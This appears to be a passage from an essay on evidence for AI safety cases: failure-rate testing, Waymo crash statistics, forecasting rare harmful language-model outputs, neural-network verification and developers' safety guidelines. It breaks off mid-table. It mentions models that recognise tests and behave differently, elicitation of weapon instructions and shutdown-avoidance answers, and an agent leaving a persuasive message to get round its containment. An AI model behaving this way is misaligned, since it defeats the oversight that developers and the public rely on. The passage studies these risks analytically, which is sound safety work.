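Good evidence gathered before testing can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that a small program's simple design and careful inspection make engineers 90% confident that it has no faults. Assume, for simplicity, that if it does have faults, it fails on average at least once in 10,000 uses. About 7,500 trials without a failure would then make the engineers 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, compared with 30,000 trials under the earlier formula. Littlewood and Strigini think that evidence of good engineering practice mainly supports a claim about the chance that a program has no faults, which they call a "probability of perfection", and gives little support for any particular failure rate.

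The reduction in testing time is too small to make the stricter requirement practical to test. Starting with the same 90% confidence would cut the three billion clean hours to about 750 million, which would still take one copy 85,000 years. For 1,000 hours to be enough, the engineers would have to be almost 95% confident before they started, and the test would add practically nothing. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same result with a different example. After seeing 1,000 clean hours, a tester can conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if the tester already thought the chance was nearly even.

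A developer's record with earlier products is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%. The formula also assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. For large AI models, we can't be confident that they are perfect, because we know they sometimes fail.

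### What the count takes for granted

The limit of 3/*n* holds only if the trials resemble real use, the system stays the same, and somebody recognises every failure.

To satisfy the first condition, testers need a representative sample, drawn at random from real uses so that each kind of case turns up about as often as it will in practice. A large collection of cases that engineers found interesting doesn't qualify. Repetition can also make a sample look larger than it is. If testers run 300 prompts 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the prompt, they have 300 independent trials, not 30,000, and the limit is one in 100.

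Even a good sample goes out of date when people start using the system differently. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one chemistry question in 1,000 and never fails on anything else. If 1% of requests concern chemistry, it fails once in 100,000 requests. If chemistry rises to 20% of requests, it fails once in 5,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

Adversaries cause a worse problem because they don't choose their requests at random. A prompt that defeats the safeguards may be extremely rare in ordinary use, but an attacker who finds it can repeat it and share it with others. Test results can also be unrepresentative if the model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

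Updates violate the second condition. Strictly, each update resets the count to zero unless the developer can show that the change did not make any failure more likely. That is hard to show even for conventional software, where a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed. With an AI model, further training to improve one ability may alter behaviour that seems unrelated. A developer who releases a new version every month can accumulate a very large number of trials but have only a month's evidence about any one version.

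The third condition can fail without anyone noticing. If reviewers recognise only a fraction *d* of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(*dn*). At *d* = 10%, 30,000 trials with no recognised failures support a limit of one in 1,000, rather than the one in 10,000 they would support if reviewers recognised every failure. A subtle security hole in a model's code, or medical advice that will hurt someone next year, is much harder to recognise than a stopped pump.

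The method does not work for rare catastrophes, even if all three conditions hold. The target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a yearly probability below one in ten million, would take 30 million years without a catastrophe to demonstrate. Testers would also have to count a proxy, such as dangerous answers, and estimate how often it would lead to mass deaths. Even if they arrived at a probability that low, the chance of a flaw in the argument would probably be higher.

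### Self-driving cars

Driverless taxis suit the method unusually well. Crashes are frequent enough to count, miles driven are a natural unit, and human drivers are a standard for comparison. Early estimates were still discouraging. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The table applies the report's formula to three kinds of event, at 95% confidence and assuming no failures during the test. The last column uses the report's imaginary fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

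| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | about 4 weeks |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | about 9 weeks |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |

No real fleet would avoid every crash for that long. If the cars' fatality rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

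Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since gathered most of its evidence by carrying passengers. In the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, with those of human drivers in the same four areas.

| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
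|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

These figures depend on which human driving the researchers used for comparison. Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving late at night and in dense districts, where people crash more often. Human drivers who covered the same places at the same hours would crash between 1.41 and 1.71 times as often as the average local driver, so Scanlon and colleagues compared Waymo's crash rate with this higher one. Without the adjustment, the 82% reduction would still have been roughly 69% to 75%.

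Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the descriptions of crashes that companies must report to the federal government, including trivial incidents such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of the 736 incidents in their final sample. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers.

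IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) bases its comparison on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower overall, almost the same as in Waymo's own study. IIHS could not do the calculation for Waymo's competitors because they don't publish how many miles they drive without a human driver.

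Insurance claims are a third measure of safety. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison in which Waymo vehicles, over 25.3 million miles, had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. When the comparison included only the newest human-driven cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

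Waymo updates its software, so these studies combine the records of many versions. Even so, the results have stayed similar as the company changed its cars and moved into new cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study from when Waymo had driven only 7.1 million driverless miles, which already found an 80% reduction in crashes with injuries. The studies use somewhat different benchmarks, but their consistency suggests that past updates have not made the cars much worse, though it cannot show that the next update will be harmless.

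### Why common harms are easier to measure

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to the company's figures, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about 180. A few misclassified crashes or one very bad week would hardly change the result.

The evidence is weaker for deaths. The total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure assumes no deaths. At the average American rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo's cars kill less often. In July 2026, Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* still called fatal crashes too rare for an immediate, direct comparison.

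After only 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo could already report a statistically significant 86% reduction in crashes with injuries. But it estimated that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 30% of the time, so a record with no such crashes would have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

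Common harms also leave more records, because police, hospitals and insurers have their own reasons to document injuries. This makes it harder for a company to miss or hide one. Most crashes that injure someone do limited damage, so society can tolerate learning from them, but a developer can't wait for a few hundred AI catastrophes to calculate a rate.

Even in this favourable case, the statistics come too late to inform the original decision to deploy, because Waymo had to let its cars drive without a human before it could count driverless crashes. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and later uses the crash record to check that process.

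### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The formula 3/*n* treats all clean trials alike, but some may have come much closer to failure than others. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 999 refusals and one dangerous answer, and a tester who tries it once will probably record a clean result.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this hidden variation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each prompt in a test set, they measure the "elicitation probability", the probability that the model responds with the behaviour they are worried about. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts, and extrapolate to a much larger number of prompts.

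The projection relies on a pattern among the riskiest prompts. If *Q* is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches, −log(−log *Q*) plotted against log *n* is roughly a straight line for large *n*. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test set and extend it to larger *n*. In the invented example below, testers measure the top two rows and calculate the others.

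| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 15,000 | Projected |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3,000 | Projected |

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, designed to extract instructions for making that substance. The researchers made forecasts from small sets of these prompts and checked them against much larger ones. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating thousands of replies.

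Researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of sizes they tried, including some with smaller test sets, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ones. This advantage is important because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

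A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled whole replies and counted those that contained a key piece of information about the substance. They then predicted whether any prompt in the larger set would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. They also tested whether different instructions could make a model choose answers to multiple-choice questions that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability was five percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. But a model may act differently in real work than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

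Forecasting improves on waiting for failures and could give a developer time to repair a weakness before many people find it, but its accuracy is still modest for a safety case. If a forecast of one in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of ten, the true rate could be one in 1,000. The experiments also projected at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while a company that tests 1,000 prompts and then answers a billion requests would have to project six. Jones and colleagues expect the straight line to continue, but checking this would require generating millions or billions of prompts.

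Like the simpler formula, the forecasts need a representative sample. Jones and colleagues drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they tested the forecasts on more prompts but not on different kinds of prompts. They acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that people will find new uses for it. They suggest building the test set from past requests or a small trial release, and updating the forecasts during use. This would help with gradual changes in ordinary requests, but less with an attacker who invents a new technique.

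### Which population?

A developer who makes a method-based argument has to show that the method would probably have revealed the danger. Testing on a representative sample removes much of that burden. The testers don't need a list of hazards or a theory of what causes failures, because a random sample will include each cause about as often as real use does. They also get a number that other people can check. But they have to define the population of uses that the number describes, and they can't settle that choice by collecting more data.

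Whether a self-driving car is safer than human drivers depends on where those drivers are. Waymo found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often as those in Boston. A car with a fatality rate halfway between the two would be much safer than drivers in Memphis but much more dangerous than drivers in Boston. Waymo's crash comparisons leave out freeways, and its main cities get little snow, so a regulator in Minneapolis cannot use the results to predict how safe the cars would be there in January.

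Measuring a general-purpose AI model's failure rate over the wrong population of requests can hide the danger. Suppose that one request in ten million comes from someone who is seriously trying to make a weapon, and that the model gives useful help half the time. Its failure rate over all requests is then only one in 20 million, even though it fails on half of the requests that matter most. At a billion requests a day, that is 50 failures a day.

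The developer should therefore estimate a separate rate for those people. But few of them will volunteer for a study, and a random sample of 30,000 ordinary requests would almost certainly contain none of theirs. Testers would have to imitate them, so the doubts about whether a red team is as skilled and persistent as a real attacker apply here too. Testers would also need a hazard analysis, or something like it, to decide which groups to imitate, and the rates they measured would not cover any group the analysis missed.

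## Can formal verification provide a guarantee?

A formal proof can cover every case in a range, whereas tests and operating records cover only the cases that people have tried or met. It shows that a mathematical model of the system satisfies a specification, provided that certain assumptions hold. This is a guarantee in the earlier sense of proof of one property, but not in the sense of proof that harm is impossible.

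### Verifying a network by hand

A neural network consists mostly of simple arithmetic, so anyone can verify a small one on paper. This one has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and one output, *y*:

h₁ = ReLU(2*a* − *b*)

h₂ = ReLU(*b* − *a*)

*y* = h₁ − 3h₂

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose *a* is always between 0.9 and 1.1, and *b* is always between 0.4 and 0.6. The specification is that *y* must be positive.

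1. The lowest possible value of 2*a* − *b* is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, and the highest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both are positive, so h₁ lies between 1.2 and 1.8.
2. The lowest possible value of *b* − *a* is 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.7, and the highest is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Both are negative, so h₂ is always zero.
3. Therefore *y* equals h₁ and lies between 1.2 and 1.8.

These three steps cover all of the infinitely many allowed pairs of inputs. A tester who tried a million pairs would also have found no failure, but could not have ruled out a failure on an untested pair.

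The proof depends on the input range. If *a* can fall to 0.4, then *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.6 give *y* = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, which breaks the rule. Engineers call such a pair a counterexample.

The proof does not show that a positive *y* means "safe". Suppose *a* and *b* are readings from two hospital sensors, and a positive *y* means "keep this patient on the ventilator". The engineers have proved that the network gives this advice for all readings in the range, so it will always give the wrong advice to any patient with those readings who should come off the ventilator.

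This way of passing ranges through a network is called interval bound propagation. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of its main weakness. A network takes two inputs between −1 and 1, computes their sum and their difference, and adds the two results. The output is twice the first input, so it cannot exceed 2. The sum and the difference cannot both equal 2 at the same time, but the interval method treats them as if they could, so it gives an upper limit of 4. A verifier that uses only this method would therefore answer "unknown" when asked to prove that the output never exceeds 3. Such a method is sound, because it never certifies a false property, but incomplete, because it fails to certify some true ones.

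A complete verifier would then split the problem. If it treats positive and negative values of the second input separately, the upper limit is 3 in each half, which proves the property. But each further split can double the number of pieces. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of units that are on or off. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. Practical tools therefore use tighter bounds to avoid most of the splitting.

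### How large a network can researchers verify?

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools took part in the latest round. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the main track's 3,373 problems within the time limits, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The competition has grown since the previous year, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams.

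The table shows some of the networks. Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | Similar sentences get the same label. |
| Help aircraft avoid collisions | 13,000 | The advice follows ten rules. |
| Recognise images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change to the pixels does not change the label. |
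| Predict when an aircraft part will wear out | 60,000–262,000 | The prediction stays within an expected range. |
| Recognise images with the VGG-16 network | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels do not change the label. |

Most of the networks had no more than a few million parameters, and the largest, VGG-16, appeared in only 18 problems. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had 175 billion, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG-16. The transformers in the competition have the same basic design as today's language models but only two or three layers.

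Proof can also be hard to obtain for small networks. One set of test problems used image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify. One of these labelled 57% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 35% that the label was right and that no small change to the pixels would alter it. A more accurate classifier labelled 85% correctly, and the verifier could prove the same for 60%, though against even smaller changes. On another 14%, the verifier reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

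Memory is another constraint. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's experiments, the main layer of a network took up about 4 gigabytes, but verification needed nearly 27. Sharing the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed, but made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Another way of sharing it left the bounds unchanged but cut peak memory by little more than a third. More hardware will help researchers verify larger networks, but it does not remove the need for splitting.

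### What would anyone prove about a chatbot?

Even if memory were unlimited, someone would still have to describe the inputs that the proof should cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier which can only query a language model may have to try every possible input. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten items. A verifier that examines the model's internal arithmetic can cover many inputs at once, as in the small network, but only if the inputs have a compact formal description, such as "all numbers between 0.9 and 1.1". The phrase "all requests for help with a weapon" is not a formal description, so a verifier could not use it in this way.

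The sentence classifier in the competition is an example of how researchers work around this. Its designers wanted to be sure that a chatbot recognises when somebody asks whether it is human. They generated variations of each question, used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. The verifier then tried to prove that a small network gives every point in the box the same label. A successful proof covers that network but not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new way of asking the question could fall outside the box.

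Developers can instead check each action that a model proposes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, calls this kind of monitoring the most mature approach and the only one with demonstrated commercial use. But the monitoring's guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to complete their tasks safely.

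### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people think proofs about advanced AI are impossible in principle. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, describes how popular accounts of a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues gave this impression. The Alfonseca paper draws on results about the limits of computation, including Rice's theorem, which states that no program can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about the behaviour of every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

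*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the reasoning with an imaginary verifier that can always tell whether a program will ever produce a harmful output. Somebody could write a program that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the program's own code. The program then produces a harmful output if the verdict is "safe" and only harmless outputs if the verdict is "harmful". The verdict is wrong either way, so no such verifier can exist.

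This rules out a universal verifier that always gives a correct answer, but not a verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" or a proof about one particular program. For example, we can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never print anything else.

Ordinary neural networks are also much simpler than the theorem's arbitrary programs. As Melo and colleagues point out, a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always stops, and it has a finite number of possible inputs. The theorem therefore does not rule out verifying such a network, since in principle someone could check every input. In practice, researchers need shortcuts such as bounds, because even a small black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, with eight bits for each pixel, has 2⁶²⁷² possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits. An AI agent that can work indefinitely and store unlimited notes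 is closer to the theorem's arbitrary programs, but its developer can limit both.

Engineers can also design a system so that the proof is easy. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a filter that checks every output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The whole system then satisfies the filter's definition of "acceptable", however complicated the model inside it. The proof is valid, but someone still has to write the definition, which is the hardest part. For a chatbot, the filter would have to recognise every harmful answer.

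*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves a related limit. No fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy, because some compliant cases are too complex for it. A cautious developer can preserve safety by refusing to run whatever the verifier cannot certify, but this makes the AI less useful. If the verifier rejects most of what makes the AI valuable, the developer will be tempted to run the uncertified cases anyway.

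### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

The most ambitious plan for building provable systems comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. Their proposal has three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are;
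- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

For the hospital software, a rule about outputs might forbid certain recommendations when the recorded oxygen level is low. A rule about effects might require that fewer than one patient in 10,000 suffers a dangerous fall in oxygen after coming off the ventilator. Proving that the software meets the second rule would require a model of how patients' lungs respond.

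Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. At level 3, human experts have fully checked a model of causes and effects. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a faithful simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications have their own scale, up to a complete description of everything humans might want. A single system can mix levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher one of the people around it.

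They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, partly because the system might behave well only when it recognises a test. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding how a system works, but a weaker one for formal guarantees, because bridge engineers achieved the improvement mostly through approximate calculations, generous safety margins and inspections.

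### Can anyone model the world well enough?

According to a critique on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, mathematical proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Engineers used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. This could show that the design was free of certain errors, but not that the spacecraft would land. Proving that a new virus is harmless would be far harder. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was a leading achievement, while a human body has trillions of cells and an illness can last for years. Even a perfect simulation would need accurate data about the body's initial state.

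In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that developers who adopt the framework still have to persuade everyone that the world model matches the world, so they have only moved the problem. He would prefer them to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex, and they give three replies. One is that the world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose that the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and that a verifier has proved a plan safe for *n* steps. The plan will then be safe in reality with probability at least

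(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If *ε* is one in a million, a 1,000-step plan is safe with a probability of at least 99.9%. If *ε* is one in 1,000, the guaranteed minimum is only 37%. This sensibly makes the guarantee depend on the quality of the model, but *ε* does not come from the proof. Someone has to estimate it from tests, records or expert judgement, with the difficulties those involve.

They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. Finally, they argue that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Safety cases share this advantage. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and people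 may be less likely to check them if the result is called a guarantee.

Some of the disagreement is about how strong a guarantee the proposal offers. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the British programme that grew out of it, objects to the critique's suggestion that supporters expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. The specification can allow for some probability of harm, and the aim is to quantify it. This answers the complaint about absolute certainty, but a sound upper limit of one in a million on that probability would still require a very good world model.

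People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the system to be safe for all of it. A range that is too narrow will leave out things people do, but if it includes anyone's worst behaviour, almost no advice will count as safe, since someone could misuse it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, explains that it is meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, because they might exploit human psychology. One commenter replies that nobody knows how to model or specify this.

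Supporters have a better answer when they restrict what the AI can do. For example, the AI might never talk to people and only produce plans for running a power grid, which a verifier checks before anyone uses them. The commenter asks how much economically valuable work could be done under this restriction, which seems to be the right question.

A narrower specification can also avoid the need for a model of the human body. It would be extraordinarily difficult to prove that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything harmful, but proving that its software rejects every sequence on a fixed list is an ordinary software verification problem. The proof would not show that the list includes every dangerous sequence, or that nobody can bypass the software, but it would remove one way for the machine to fail.

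### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme based on these ideas with £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

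They have since dropped that aim. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann explains that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says he cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the project because he expected that ordinary frontier models would soon have many of the same abilities. The programme moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof.

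ARIA later cancelled a second phase of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. The projects include work on containing AI agents and on code that runs on millions of Android devices. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann now directs it with Dalrymple as an adviser.

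ARIA says it still believes in the vision and attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so the change does not refute the original proposal. But the programme has moved to a problem where much of the "world" researchers must model is a computer, which people designed and can describe exactly. Researchers elsewhere still want to pursue the larger goal. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its priorities, although it accepts that suitable world models remain difficult to build.

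### Bugs in verified systems

Formally verified software can still contain bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. Other researchers had formally verified all three, but the study found 16 bugs, some of which could crash a server or return wrong results.

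| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk or operating system | 11 |
| The specification | 3 |
| The verification tools | 2 |
| The verified protocols themselves | 0 |

One system's proof was mathematically correct but assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice. The system's communication method allows duplicates, so the proof did not cover the network it actually used.

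The last row is encouraging because it shows that proof worked where the engineers had applied it. The bugs were in the assumptions and surrounding parts, so testers can focus on those. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for them that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Ammann cites a more favourable example, a programme by the American defence research agency DARPA in which verified software withstood sustained red-team attacks, including on a manned helicopter.

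Tools that verify neural networks have bugs. In the 2026 competition, one tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, mainly because of a last-minute programming error. Two other tools gave 94 and 58 such answers, and even the winner gave one. The real number of mistakes could be higher, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. A tool that wrongly reports a proof still gets full points if no other tool finds a counterexample.

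The organisers partly deal with this by including problems whose answers are already known. For one set, researchers turned 100 logical puzzles, half of them solvable, into neural networks, so they knew in advance what a correct tool would report. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verification methods treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and different software may round them differently. The real network can therefore behave differently from the one in the proof when an input is very close to the boundary between two answers. The competition's organisers chose one version of the software to settle disputes over such inputs, which makes the competition fair but does not help a hospital that uses another version.

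### When AI writes the proofs

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reported about 20 person-years of work on proofs for 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines per person per year, though that work included developing methods that others could reuse. According to Ammann, AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a human team once produced in months, so people could never verify it all by hand.

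AI can lower the cost of formal verification because nobody has to trust the author of a proof. A small program called a trusted kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so an AI can make thousands of bad attempts before producing one that passes. Programmers still need to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for experts to examine closely.

AI has also made verification tools easier to build. A small team used Anthropic's Claude to write the code for Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, which builds on years of research. The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, though it could still have bugs. These results suggest that the skill and time needed to write a good verifier are falling fast.

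Making proofs easier to produce does not make it easier to decide what to prove. Suppose a programmer asks for a program that sorts a list but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and a trusted kernel would accept the proof. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, software that never recommends taking a patient off a ventilator satisfies the rule about low oxygen levels, but it would keep patients on ventilators too long, which is also dangerous.

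Unlike sorting, most of what people want from AI is not easy to specify completely. They might ask an AI to translate their wishes into formal language, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that such translations usually have the right form but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on a mistranslation could give false assurance. If the same AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, all three can be consistent and still not match what the user wanted.

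Ammann recognises this problem. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people need to check carefully. The programme is therefore paying for tools that would show people surprising examples and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable. Better tools can make the consequences of a specification easier to see, but a proof cannot settle whether a one-in-a-million risk of death is acceptable.

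Outsiders also need to know that a proof applies to the system they are using. A company could publish a valid proof about one model and run another on its servers, deliberately or by mistake. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. Existing techniques from computer security may help, but they would have to work for much larger systems.

### What a proof adds to a safety case

Suppose the hospital's engineers have proved that their software never recommends taking a patient off the ventilator while the recorded oxygen level is below the limit. To conclude that patients are safe from this danger, they need several claims that the proof does not cover.

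| Further claim | How it could be false | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The rule captures the danger. | A patient has enough oxygen but is too exhausted to breathe alone. | Review by doctors, records of past patients |
| The recorded oxygen level is right. | A sensor slips off a finger. | Sensor trials, alarms |
| The hospital runs the software that the engineers verified. | A supplier installs an update. | Checks of the installed version |
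| Staff understand the recommendations. | A nurse takes a blank screen for approval. | Observation on the ward |
| The proof is correct. | The verification tool has a bug. | A second, independent checker |

If these five claims were independent and the engineers were 98% confident in each, they would be about 90% confident in the conclusion. The figures are invented, but they show how an argument can be fairly uncertain even when it includes a mathematical proof. A safety case can cover the sensor, the staff and the choice of rule, which the proof leaves out, but it has to rely on evidence that could be misleading.

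Within its limits, though, a proof is far stronger than a test. A sound proof has perfect sensitivity, as defined earlier, to violations of its specification, because a system that violates the specification cannot be soundly proved to meet it. Even after a long run of clean trials, an attacker may find an input that violates the specification, but a proof that covers every possible input rules this out. A model's ability to recognise tests would not matter, because the proof would cover its behaviour both in tests and in real use.

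For frontier AI, these advantages are currently achievable mainly for the software around the model. Engineers might prove that an agent's program cannot open a network connection or read files outside one folder, without understanding how the model works. This would greatly strengthen a control argument, since the red team would no longer have to search for flaws in that part of the system. The agent could still use its permitted folder to leave a persuasive message for an employee, and the developer would need other evidence that the employee won't do what the agent asks.

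## What do AI developers claim for their own safety cases?

AI developers claim much less than proof for their own safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines on what its staff should document before starting or continuing a major training run. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A more capable model may do things that nobody designed and that the previous model never did, so evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one.

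That is a good reason to expect weaker arguments, but not to accept less careful procedures. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's safety framework before leaving the company, thinks AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. A company can adopt many of these practices without understanding its models any better. An OpenAI spokesperson replies in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

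### What OpenAI wants before a training run

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model by staff or the public. Training itself can be dangerous because the model often uses software tools while it learns. In July 2026, a security incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards for training, testing and deployment.

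The technical safeguards fall into three areas.

| Area | Main safeguards | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
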